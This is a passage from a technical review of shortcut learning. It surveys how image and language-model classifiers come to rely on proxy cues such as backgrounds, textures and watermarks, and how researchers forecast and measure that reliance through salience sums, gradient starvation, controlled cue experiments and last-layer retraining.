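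Setting the background to zero in the input to the original, frozen classifier also removes 2.94 from the sum and gives −0.74, the same total as retraining. The totals match because each weight in this model depends only on how often its own feature agrees with the label, so neutralising the background leaves the other weights unchanged. Substituting a random background instead gives a total of 2.20 half the time and −3.68 the other half, so the frozen classifier gets half of these pictures right. Two suppression tests that are both meant to remove the background can therefore give different accuracies.

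Alavi states exactly when such a reversal happens. Neutralising a helpful proxy with salience $s_j$ turns a right answer into a wrong one if and only if

$$0 < M \le s_j$$

where $M$ is the total beforehand. In the example, 2.20 lies between 0 and 2.94. The answer would have survived if the body of the car had agreed with the label 97% of the time, which gives it a salience of 3.48 and leaves a total of 0.54.

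Neutralising a proxy always improves the worst case, where every remaining proxy misleads, because it removes one term from the opposing side. In the example, the lowest total rises from −3.68 to −0.74, and to 2.20 once the object is neutralised too. Similarly, accuracy in UrbanCars rose on pictures where both cues misled, even as it fell in one of the other groups. The rule also implies that once a proxy has no weight, pictures where it misleads should be no harder than pictures where it helps. The balanced networks come close to this. With the background balanced, accuracy fell by 36.4 points when only the object misled and by 35.8 when both cues did.

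All of these forecasts use only the proportions in the training data, so a developer could make them before training a model. The developer would need a list of the cues and a way to measure how well each one predicts the label.

### How well the sum predicts

Alavi first tested the rule on artificial data built to satisfy its assumptions, with three or five proxies and 100,000 training examples. Across 19,200 combinations of neutralised proxy and test group, the rule correctly predicted the direction of the change in accuracy 99.4% of the time, and 98.4% of the losses it predicted occurred. Because the data came from the mathematical model itself, these results mostly confirm that the algebra still holds with a finite sample.

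The rule is much less reliable when the edits are incomplete. When Alavi edited only half the training examples, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. In the worked example, if half the pictures keep their original background, the background still agrees with the label 72.5% of the time and has a salience of 0.97. With a misleading object, the total is $2.20 + 0.97 - 2.94 = 0.23$, so the answer stays right. If we treat a weakened cue as absent, we will predict reversals that don't happen.

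Alavi then trained image networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs that also carried four artificial proxies: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each proxy matched the label 95% of the time. The ordinary network scored 99.2% on the usual mix and 0% when all four proxies indicated the wrong animal. Alavi also trained networks with every possible subset of the proxies neutralised and tested each network on every combination of misleading cues, which gave 512 comparisons. Accuracy changed significantly in 72.5% of them, and 97.6% of those changes were in the predicted direction.

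Almost any theory would predict that removing a helpful cue lowers accuracy and removing a misleading one raises it, so getting the direction right is a fairly weak test. A more demanding test is whether the effects of individual cues can be added to predict their combined effect. Alavi measured how much reversing each cue alone changed a network's score on each picture, then added these changes to forecast accuracy when several cues were reversed together. The forecasts accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy across networks and groups, so a developer who has run conflict tests on single cues may be able to predict the result of combining them. This forecast requires access to the trained network, whereas the original rule required only the training data.

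The proportions alone predict the size of each effect less well. In a second experiment, Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water and stamped some with a watermark. The background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%, so the formula gives saliences of 2.94 and 2.20. The trained network's measured saliences were 4.4 and 2.6, so the formula got the order right but underestimated the gap.

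The reversal also appeared in these photographs. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Of the 16 changes Alavi examined, 12 were consistent and at least one percentage point, and all 12 were in the predicted direction.

Two predictions failed. According to the rule, once every misleading proxy in a group has been neutralised, neutralising a helpful one as well should make no difference. In the cat and dog networks, doing so lowered performance by 8.5 points on average. The rule assumes that the goal-relevant feature indicates the correct answer, but the animal was hard to recognise in these small pictures, and helpful proxies had been leading the network to the correct answer when it misidentified the animal.

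The other failure concerned faulty edits, which change the goal-relevant feature as well as the proxy. Suppose the car's body agrees with the label 97% of the time and the object is the only remaining proxy. If just over 2% of the edits also swap the car but keep the old label, the body's agreement falls to 95% and it loses its advantage over the object. For the bird photographs, Alavi had preregistered predictions that accuracy would break down once 10% of edits were faulty with only the background neutralised, and 50% with both proxies neutralised. It broke down at much lower rates. A revised formula gives 3% and 21%, which fits the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing the failure. The revision accounts for the fact that only 21% of the birds were waterbirds, which biases the network towards the more common answer.

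### Cues that hide behind other cues

The sum also explains how a suppression test can miss a cue that matters. Suppose a goal-relevant feature has salience 1 and two proxies have salience 0.8 each. When all three favor the same answer, the total is 2.6. Reversing either proxy alone lowers it to 1, so the answer stays the same and neither proxy seems to matter. Reversing both lowers the total to −0.6, which makes the answer wrong.

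Alavi gave the cat and dog networks eight proxies. In three of five training runs, randomising one proxy changed no answers because the other proxies kept them the same. Measuring the change in the network's score, which moves even when the answer does not, revealed all eight. Neutralising four of the proxies lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

A developer can only use this calculation if they know which cues to include. Alavi tried to find the cues automatically by comparing pictures that a network got wrong, or nearly wrong, with pictures it classified confidently and correctly. Language and vision models described the differences and proposed cues, and the system then edited each proposed cue to see whether the network's score changed. The target, set in advance, was to identify the known proxies in at least four of five datasets. The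 system identified them in two datasets under a strict scoring rule and in four under a lenient one that accepted plurals such as "watermarks".

The test of the proposed cues was initially too easy to pass. It confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as swapping one water background for another. The false confirmations disappeared after Alavi added a comparison with placebo edits.

When the system had ready-made exact edits for both UrbanCars proxies, accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.0% to 94.1%. When it had to generate its own edits, accuracy reached 72.0%. Many of the generated edits failed to change the proxy.

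### Why networks depart from the sum

In UrbanCars the body of the car defines the label, so its true $p$ is 1, its logistic salience is infinite, and by that measure no proxy could outweigh it. The 90% in the worked example can only describe a network that recognises the body imperfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift!* that ordinary training produces reliance on shortcuts even when the goal-relevant feature determines the label and the shortcut adds no information, so something about the training itself must favour the proxy.

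The logistic sum leaves out some of the competition between features. In the sum, adding a watermark to the training pictures would not change the weight on the background. *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared networks trained on pictures with informative backgrounds, informative watermarks or both. When the cues became random, the networks trained with watermarks alone did best, those trained with both came second, and those trained with backgrounds alone did worst. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the watermark had reduced reliance on the background. If so, removing the watermark before training could increase that reliance, but blanking it in pictures given to a frozen network could not.

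**Gradient starvation.** Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss. For a classifier with two labels, the usual loss is the cross-entropy. If $m$ is the score in favour of the right label, the loss on one example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and the size of the correction it produces is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

At the start, $m$ is near zero and this factor is 0.5. Suppose the network quickly learns to use the background, which raises $m$ to 3 on most pictures. The factor drops to 0.047, and at $m = 6$ it is 0.0025. Every feature in a picture shares that factor, so the network now learns very little about the body of the car, however informative it is. In the Rescorla–Wagner example, a shared error limited learning about the light and the tone in much the same way.

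The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, which described frequent features preventing a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) formally define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. In a simplified model of very wide networks, they prove that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples.

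A slight change in the training data can make a network ignore a feature it would otherwise use. In one experiment, a small network learned to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training and several standard remedies did not make it use the vertical coordinate as well.

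Pezeshki and colleagues tested a remedy that penalises large output scores, so that learning an easy feature still leaves enough error for the network to learn others. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could predict only 75% of them, while colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. In the test images, colour agreed only 10% of the time. An ordinary network classified 23.7% of the test images correctly, and the penalised one 68.4%.

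Colour was the more predictive feature, so the logistic sum would also have favoured it, and the ordinary network's failure does not prove starvation. A cue-removal test is more informative. When the researchers erased the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. Only the ordinary network was completely confident in its answers. With the digits restored, the penalised network responded to shape strongly enough to override colour. Someone who saw only the networks' accuracy on the blank coloured images would have expected them to behave alike. The researchers tuned both networks using the test images, so the result shows what the penalty can do but was not predicted in advance.

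Because of starvation, a frozen network may never have learned an alternative to fall back on. This seems to have happened in Alavi's cat and dog networks, which were trained from scratch. Retraining only the last layer with the proxies neutralised raised accuracy on the worst group to 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for retraining the whole network. The bird network had already been trained on ImageNet, and retraining its last layer was enough to reach 95.7%, so its earlier layers must already have represented the birds well.

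When every feature agrees with the label in every training example, many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Training a linear classifier by gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss gradually moves its boundary towards the one with the largest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

Maximising the margin favours features with large numerical values. Suppose the goal-relevant feature is +1 or −1 and the proxy is +2 or −2, and the training examples lie at $(1, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. A boundary that uses only the goal-relevant feature has a margin of 1, and one that uses only the proxy has a margin of 2. The widest possible margin is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, which requires weights in the ratio 1 to 2. With weights of 1 and 2, the goal-relevant feature contributes 1 (its weight times its value) to the total for the first example, and the proxy contributes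 4. If the proxy changes to −2 while the goal-relevant feature stays at +1, the total is 1 − 4 = −3 and the classifier follows the proxy, even though both features were perfect predictors in training.

Alavi shows that the additive rule still holds in this case, with the square of a feature's size as its salience. Forecasting now requires the size of each feature as the learner represents it, whereas the logistic version requires only a count of how often each cue agrees with the label. For a deep network, nobody can determine those sizes from the training data.

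**Patterns that the network learns first.** Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use a tool called the neural tangent kernel to describe which features a network learns easily. The kernel assigns a number to each pair of examples, which measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. From these numbers, one can calculate a set of output patterns, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue $\lambda$. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error remaining in a pattern after time $t$ is a fraction

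$$e^{-\eta\lambda t}$$

of what it was at the start, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1, then by the time the network has removed 95% of the error in the first, it has removed only 26% in the second.

Lim and colleagues work out the patterns for a linear network whose training data falls into clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Directions that point towards the biggest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. When a proxy agrees with the label in 95% of examples, the biggest clusters are those where the two agree, so the network learns the proxy first.

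The advantage can last after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on the direction of a cluster that makes up a share $\pi$ of the data has size

$$\frac{\pi}{v+\pi}$$

where $v$ is the average variance within the clusters. Take two clusters with 45% and 5% of the data. If $v$ is 0.5, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about five to one. If $v$ is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. A rare combination of cues therefore has little influence when examples vary a lot, and almost as much as a common one when they are nearly identical.

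This result uses squared error, so it does not depend on a preference for wide margins. Lim and colleagues also show that proxies can still dominate under the penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues proposed. They conclude that the preference for wide margins is not the only major cause of shortcut learning. Their proofs cover linear networks, but they found similar tendencies in deeper ones, measuring a feature's availability by how closely it matches the top patterns.

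The details of training can also affect which feature a network relies on. In the model that Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) present in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, gradient descent favours the shortcut when every step uses all the training data, and the goal-relevant feature when each step uses a small random batch, as is more common. The model assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour, and adding random noise to the images increased it. The network learned colour first, and the digits became dominant only later. A forecast for such a network therefore has to specify the batch size and when training stops, as well as the data.

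### What the training data cannot settle

Even if these models improved, a developer could not use them to work out from the training data alone which feature is the right one. Alavi gives a short proof for two features. Suppose the first feature defines the label and the second only tends to occur with the label. An explanation with the two roles swapped implies exactly the same training data, in the same proportions.

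The accounts disagree only about inputs where the features conflict, such as Spanish prose for the code classifier. Any answer a classifier gives on these inputs is right under one account and wrong under the other, so its accuracies under the two accounts add up to 100%, and at least one is no better than chance.

More data of the same kind or a larger network would not help, because both accounts fit any amount of such data equally well. The developer needs information from elsewhere. Alavi's edits provide some, because someone has to decide that a sedan on a forest road is still a city car. Data from a second source, where the cues appear together less often, can also help if the developer has reason to believe that the right feature keeps the same relation to the label in both sources and the other does not.

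Developers can still forecast which feature a classifier will follow despite the proof, because training produces the same classifier under either account. In the example with features of size 1 and 2, the widest-margin classifier follows the larger feature whenever the two conflict. A developer can predict this with certainty without knowing whether the classifier will score 0% or 100% on those inputs.

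## Training experiments with images and synthetic data

Researchers measure how easily a deep network can use each feature by experiment, because nobody can calculate it from the training data alone. They create images or strings of numbers in which several cues predict the label, train networks on them, and test the networks on new examples where the cues disagree or one is missing.

### Equally good cues

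Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, first tested image networks with random, untrained weights. They drew objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, passed the pictures through each network, and trained a linear classifier to read one property, such as colour, from the activity in the network's upper layers. The classifier's accuracy measures the property's *decodability*. In both network designs they tried, AlexNet and ResNet-50, colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture.

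Next they trained networks on pictures in which two properties always went together, so that either one gave the right label. After training, colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. For both pairs and in both designs, the property that was easier to decode after training had also been easier to decode before it. The other property sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly, but it often remained partly decodable.

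Hermann and Lampinen suggest examining untrained networks to predict which features a network might use, which takes little compute. But two pairs of properties are a small sample, and decodability only shows what a network represents, which may include properties that have no effect on its answers.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) based the experiments in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person has to work out which rule to sort cards by and then switch when the rule changes. In the training pictures, an object's colour, shape, size and orientation all indicated the same one of three labels. The test pictures contained every combination of the four cues, and the researchers scored each network's answers against each cue separately. A network that follows only colour scores 100% against colour and 33.3% against each of the others, because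 each of them indicates the same label as colour in a third of the test pictures.

All three types of network relied most on colour, with scores near 100%, and the result hardly changed across ten random starts. A plain feedforward network and a vision transformer scored at chance on the other cues, while a ResNet made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. In photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. These three cues together did not fully explain the networks' accuracy, so there was probably another, unlabelled cue.

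Someone who had tested one of these designs could have correctly predicted the dominant cue in the other two. The order of the cues also predicted what networks would rely on when the dominant cue was uninformative during training. Networks trained on the drawn objects then relied mainly on size instead of colour, and those trained on faces relied mainly on gender instead of ethnicity, with the remaining cues in the same order as before. But these were new networks, so the experiment does not show what a frozen network that follows colour would do with a colourless picture. Such a network's chance-level scores on the other cues don't settle this either, because colour was still visible in those tests.

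To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues examined how common each solution is among all possible settings of a network's weights. For each cue, they trained a network to follow that cue alone, shifted its weights at random, and trained it again on the pictures where all the cues agreed. The network trained on colour returned to colour even after large shifts, while the others increasingly switched to colour as the shifts grew. This suggests that colour-based solutions occupy much more of the weight space that training can reach.

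They also looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue with less than 1% error on the training pictures. Colour needed about 1,200 adjustable weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. This ranking exactly matches the ResNet's order of preference. It also fits the earlier theoretical argument that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce rules with short descriptions. The results for random shifts fit less well, since networks that followed shape withstood larger shifts than those that followed size.

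A developer could measure the smallest sufficient network for each cue before training on the ambiguous data. But the method requires labelled examples in which each cue varies separately, so it cannot rank a cue the developer hasn't noticed. Scimeca and colleagues also checked it on only four cues from one dataset.

### Easy cues that are less reliable

When all the cues are equally predictive, a network can follow the easiest one without losing training accuracy. Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether networks would rely on an easier feature when doing so lowered their accuracy. Each input was a string of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from the first 16 bits, but extracting the hard feature from the other 16 required a nonlinear combination of bits. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied more on the easy feature even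 when it agreed only 80% of the time.

Hermann and colleagues made this trade-off measurable in 2023. They generated each example from two numbers, one for the goal-relevant feature and one for the proxy, and set how often the sign of each number matched the label. They then multiplied each number by its own scale and spread it across 100 inputs. Increasing the scale makes a feature more available without changing its predictivity.

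Some use of the proxy is sensible, because it carries real information. The researchers therefore compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier for the same data. They tested both on an evenly spaced grid of values for the two features, including combinations that would be rare in training. Let $A_{\text{proxy}}$ be the proportion of answers that match the sign of the proxy, and $A_{\text{goal}}$ the proportion that match the goal-relevant feature. As long as both are at least one half, their measure of reliance on the proxy works out as

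$$R = 2\,(A_{\text{proxy}} - A_{\text{goal}})$$

$R$ is 1 for a model that follows only the proxy and −1 for one that follows only the goal-relevant feature. The *shortcut bias* is the network's $R$ minus the optimal classifier's. Suppose the network's answers match the proxy on 90% of the grid and the goal-relevant feature on 60%, while the optimal classifier's answers match the proxy on 70% and the goal-relevant feature on 80%. Then $R$ is 0.6 for the network and −0.2 for the optimal classifier, so the shortcut bias is 0.8.

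When both features agreed with the label 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. With a large enough difference in scale, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias. Linear networks showed little of it, and Hermann and colleagues proved in a simplified setting that a linear network has no such bias while a common kind of nonlinear network does.

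Here both features are sometimes wrong and training minimises squared error, so a linear model can compensate for a feature that is twice as large by halving its weight. This differs from the widest-margin example, in which the features were never wrong and a linear classifier followed the larger one.

The same preference appeared in pictures of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the object that covered more pixels, even when that object was less predictive, if it had four times the area of the other. This may help explain why networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does.

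Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, the standard collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water. The type of bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, the model's accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much further than the optimal classifier's, so the background must have had some advantage besides its predictivity.

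They then altered the training pictures in six ways they expected to make the background harder to use. They enlarged the bird, cut out patches of the background, turned the background grey, removed its fine detail and added two kinds of noise. All six changes made the networks rely more on the bird. The effects were similar in a network already trained on ImageNet when only its last layer was trained on the bird pictures. A developer could reasonably use these results to predict the direction of such a change, but they provide no common scale of availability for calculating, for example, how much larger a bird must be to offset a background that predicts the correct label 95% of the time.

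### When the harder feature wins

Networks do not always rely on the easier feature. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) tested networks on parity features. Each feature is a string of bits in which about half the positions matter, and the answer depends on whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any bit that matters reverses the answer, so a network that has found all but one of them still does no better than guessing. Longer strings make the feature less available, and random errors make it less predictive.

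In one experiment, every input contained two parity features. One had 8 bits and agreed with the label 85% of the time. The other had between 6 and 12 bits and agreed with the label 50% to 100% of the time, depending on the combination being tested. With 80,000 or more training examples, both a feedforward network and a small transformer learned to use the better feature in every combination, even when it was the longer one. Hermann and Lampinen had trained their networks on only 256 strings. Their features were different, but networks may prefer easy features partly because they have too little data to learn the hard ones.

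A larger number of weak cues can still keep a network from using a perfect one. Paren combined one perfectly predictive feature with five short ones that were right only 60% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, both networks failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits, or 14 when the weak features were only 2 bits long. They still got about 99.9% of the training examples right, presumably by memorising many of them. When the perfect feature was the only one in the data, both networks reliably learned a 16-bit version from the same number of examples. A developer who tested the feature on its own would therefore have made the wrong forecast. The weak correlations may not fully explain the failure, because adding the weak features also made the input longer and gave the networks more to search through.

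Whether a feature counts as available can also depend on how long the model trains. After 10,000 training steps on a single 18-bit feature, the transformer scored 75.7% with 8,000 training examples but only 50.1%, or chance, with 80,000. The more varied data had slowed its learning, and after 100,000 steps on the larger set it scored 100%.

Across these experiments, the transformer handled unreliable features better than the feedforward network did, but the feedforward network handled long features better. The transformer had about 35 times as many weights and was trained with different settings, so architecture alone may not explain the difference.

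### How reliable a texture is during training

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied a cue's predictivity in small steps and used both conflict tests and suppression tests. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. They assigned a texture to each category and blended a texture into each photograph.

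The *match probability* $p$ is the texture's predictivity, or how often it matches the object's category in training. Park and colleagues call this the precision of the cue. With $K$ categories, the information $I$ that the texture gives about the label, in bits, is

$$I = p\log_2(Kp) + (1-p)\log_2\frac{K(1-p)}{K-1}$$

With ten categories, the texture provides zero bits of information about the category at $p = 0.1$, where it matches no more often than chance. This rises to 0.74 bits at $p = 0.5$, 1.72 at $p = 0.75$ and 3.32 at $p = 1$, where the texture alone is enough to identify the category.

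In the first experiment, Park and colleagues trained only a simple classifier, called a probe, on top of each of six image networks that others had already trained. They trained a seventh probe on raw pixels. They tested the probes on four kinds of picture. Matched pictures kept the correlation from training, conflict pictures had a texture from the wrong category, and a third set had no added texture. In the fourth set, a blurred photograph made up 10% of each image and texture made up the rest.

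The table gives average percentages across the seven representations.

| Match probability in training | Matched: correct | Conflict: correct | Conflict: follows texture | No texture: correct | Mostly texture: follows texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 | 65.9 | 10.7 |
| 0.25 | 72.0 | 55.2 | 9.9 | 66.1 | 23.9 |
| 0.50 | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 | 65.7 | 35.8 |
| 0.75 | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 | 62.7 | 48.0 |
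| 1.00 | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 | 35.6 | 83.7 |
| 1.00, degraded pictures | 83.6 | 5.6 | 77.3 | 12.9 | 98.1 |

As the texture became more predictive, the probes did better on matched pictures and worse on conflict pictures. When the texture was fully predictive, they classified only 11.4% of the conflict pictures correctly, but 35.6% of the pictures without a texture. Chance is 10%, so the probes could still partly rely on the object when there was no texture, which the conflict test mostly failed to show.

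The representations were the same in every row, so information about the object was equally available to every probe. The drop from 65.9% to 35.6% on pictures without a texture therefore comes entirely from how the probes learned to use it.

Conflict accuracy declined slowly to 44.9% at a match probability of 0.75, then fell to 11.4% when the texture was fully predictive. Park and colleagues report a slope of −0.187 per unit of match probability up to 0.75, and extending that line to 1 would give about 40%. At 0.75, a probe is still penalised for following the texture on a quarter of the training pictures, whereas at 1 it is never penalised. A developer who measured reliance on a nearly perfect proxy could therefore badly underestimate reliance on a perfect one.

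Degrading the training pictures did not help while the texture remained fully predictive, and probes trained this way scored only 12.9% without the texture. Accuracy on matched pictures was a poor guide to accuracy when the cues conflicted. On one representation, a probe trained on half-matching textures scored 89.4% on matched pictures and 72.5% when the cues conflicted, while a probe trained on the degraded pictures scored 89.1% and 3.7%.

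Changing the strength of the overlay changed the scores but not their order. With a fully predictive texture, conflict accuracy was 28.2% for the faintest overlay and 7.8% for the strongest. In a similar experiment with handwritten digits, conflict accuracy fell from 58.9% to 0.5% as the texture went from uninformative to fully predictive. In the digit experiment, the best predictor of which representations did well after training on uninformative textures was how easily a linear classifier could decode the digit's shape. This extends Hermann and Lampinen's idea from untrained networks to trained ones.

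All these textures were artificial, and each category had exactly one. Natural textures are less regular, so the percentages should not be expected to apply to ordinary photographs. Researchers still disagree about how much standard networks rely on texture in such photographs.

### Later training can undo the benefit

Park and colleagues also trained whole networks on the CIFAR-10 pictures in two stages. In the first stage, each network was trained with textures that had one of the match probabilities above. In the second, the textures were highly predictive for every network. If early training has a lasting effect, networks first trained with uninformative textures should keep relying on the object.

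After the first stage, networks trained with a match probability of 0.10 got 30.5% of conflict pictures right, compared with 8.8% for those trained at 0.75. After one epoch (one pass through the training data) of the second stage, the 0.10 networks got only 4.7% right and followed the texture on 82.7%. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture on every conflict picture, whatever its early training.

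An early conflict test would therefore have poorly predicted these networks' behaviour after even brief further training. The loss was less complete on an easier task with four artificial shapes and four textures, where a small convolutional network scored 5.6% on conflict pictures after ordinary training and 81.2% after training that started with random textures.

The type of network also made a large difference. In a two-stage experiment with digits, Park and colleagues first trained two small networks, one convolutional and one attention-based, on fully predictive textures. After one epoch of the second stage, the convolutional network got 3.2% of conflict pictures right and the attention-based one got 48.0%. The match probability correctly predicted that both would do worse than networks with less predictive early textures, but it could not have predicted the gap between them.

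### Whether an unused feature is still there

A network that follows a proxy may also have learned the goal-relevant feature and given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed correcting this by freezing every layer except the last, then retraining that layer on a small set of examples in which the proxy no longer predicts the label. The last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers supply, so if accuracy recovers, those layers must already have represented the goal-relevant feature.

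Retraining can show that a good fallback is possible when a cue disappears, but not that the frozen model will use it. Retraining the CIFAR-10 probes on uninformative textures would give about 66% accuracy on pictures without a texture, but the probes trained on fully predictive textures reached only 35.6% on the same pictures.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) applied this test to several image and text problems in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. Networks trained in the ordinary way did nearly as well as those trained with methods designed to reduce reliance on proxies. A network's design and its earlier training on other data strongly affected how well it represented the goal-relevant feature.

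*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out that retraining the last layer works only if ordinary training has taught the network both features. This condition is often only partly met. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert found that on medical data the method could improve accuracy in the worst-affected group but left the networks susceptible to proxies. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports a similar result for CIFAR-10 photographs paired with handwritten digits. The earlier layers had mixed the two features, and retraining the last layer only partly removed the digits' influence.

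Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the damage from training with a proxy lies in each part of a network. They trained one copy of each network on pictures in which the proxy almost always matched the label, and another on clean pictures in which it carried no information about the label. The total damage is the difference between the two copies' error rates on clean test pictures. They then trained more copies in which the early layers learned from the first set of pictures and the later layers from the clean set, moving the dividing line one block of layers at a time.

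The image experiments used three proxies: a watermark on CIFAR-10 photographs, the background in Waterbirds, and a person's gender in celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour. In networks already trained on ImageNet, training only the last layer on clean pictures removed between 67% and 88% of the damage when the proxy was most common. Most of the remaining damage came from the block just before that layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov describe this as deep layers forgetting the goal-relevant feature, though in the last layer "forgetting" mostly means failing to use information that the layers below still supply.

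How much a network has left to fall back on depends on its earlier training. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet misclassified 2.1% of clean Waterbirds pictures after clean training and 18.2% after training with the proxy. A clean last layer removed 67% of that difference, leaving an error rate of about 7%. For the same network trained from scratch, the error rates were 7.1% and 36.7%, and a clean last layer removed 66% of the difference, leaving an error rate of about 17%. The proportions are almost the same, but the accuracy loss that a clean last layer could not recover was about twice as large in the network trained from scratch.

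Networks picked up the proxies themselves in earlier layers, at a depth that depended on the proxy and the network's design. They generally picked up the watermark in early or middle layers, and gender mostly in the block just before the last layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov tested whether these measurements could predict which layers to adjust to reduce reliance on a proxy. A statistical model that included the measurements accounted for 54% of the variation in how well slowing learning in particular layers worked, but only 5% to 7% of the variation in how well adjusting the penalty on large weights worked. They fitted the model to the same results it explained, so its accuracy on a new network is unknown.

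A network may barely represent a feature it does not use. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of bits, a decoder could reliably read the hard feature from a network's last hidden layer only when the network was already using it. More powerful, nonlinear decoders did little better. The input still contained the feature, and individual bits were fairly easy to decode, but the network had not combined them. If the easy feature disappeared, retraining the last layer of such a network would not be enough to make it use the hard one.

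## Forecasting which text feature a language-model classifier follows

A language model learns many features before anyone trains it to classify. During *pretraining*, it learns to predict missing or upcoming words in a large body of text, which requires learning something about grammar, topic and tone. A developer can then turn it into a classifier by *fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model's weights through further training on labelled examples, or by freezing the weights and training a probe on the model's internal activity. Because the features already exist, the developer can measure them before training the classifier and try to forecast which one it will follow.

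### Extractability

In early work, researchers fine-tuned Google's language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It classified "the judge followed the lawyer" as implied by "the lawyer followed the judge" because the two sentences share all their words. This was puzzling because probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activity with more than 90% accuracy, and word overlap coincided with the answer "follows" only 90% of the time in the training data.

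In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that two measurements predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use. One is the evidence against the proxy, meaning the share of training examples in which the proxy appears without the goal-relevant feature. The other is *extractability*, meaning how easily a classifier starting from the pretrained model can learn to detect a feature.

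They measured extractability by *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone the labels for a feature when both sides already have the texts. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs one bit per label. Both sides then train a classifier on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and so on. If the first block has $n_1$ labels and the current classifier gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability of $p_i$, the total is

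$$\text{MDL} = n_1 + \sum_{i>n_1}\log_2\frac{1}{p_i}$$

A label takes about 0.01 bits to encode if the classifier gives it a probability of 0.99, one bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. A feature that a classifier learns quickly and accurately therefore has a low minimum description length (MDL). Lovering and colleagues divided the proxy's MDL by that of the goal-relevant feature. A ratio above 1 means that the goal-relevant feature is easier to extract than the proxy.

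They first tried this on a small network, with no pretraining, that classified sequences of ten numbers. The proxy was always the presence of the number 2. When the goal-relevant feature was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the proxy. The ratio fell to 0.001 when the goal-relevant feature was whether the first number equalled the last, and the network kept following the proxy even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

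Next, Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, using 20 pairs of features. In one pair, the goal-relevant feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the proxy was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. For each pair, they found the smallest share of contradicting examples the model needed to score almost perfectly. The model needed fewer of them when the goal-relevant feature was easier to extract relative to the proxy, with a rank correlation of −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5. For some pairs where the goal-relevant feature was relatively easy to extract, the models used it even when nothing in the training data favoured it over the proxy.

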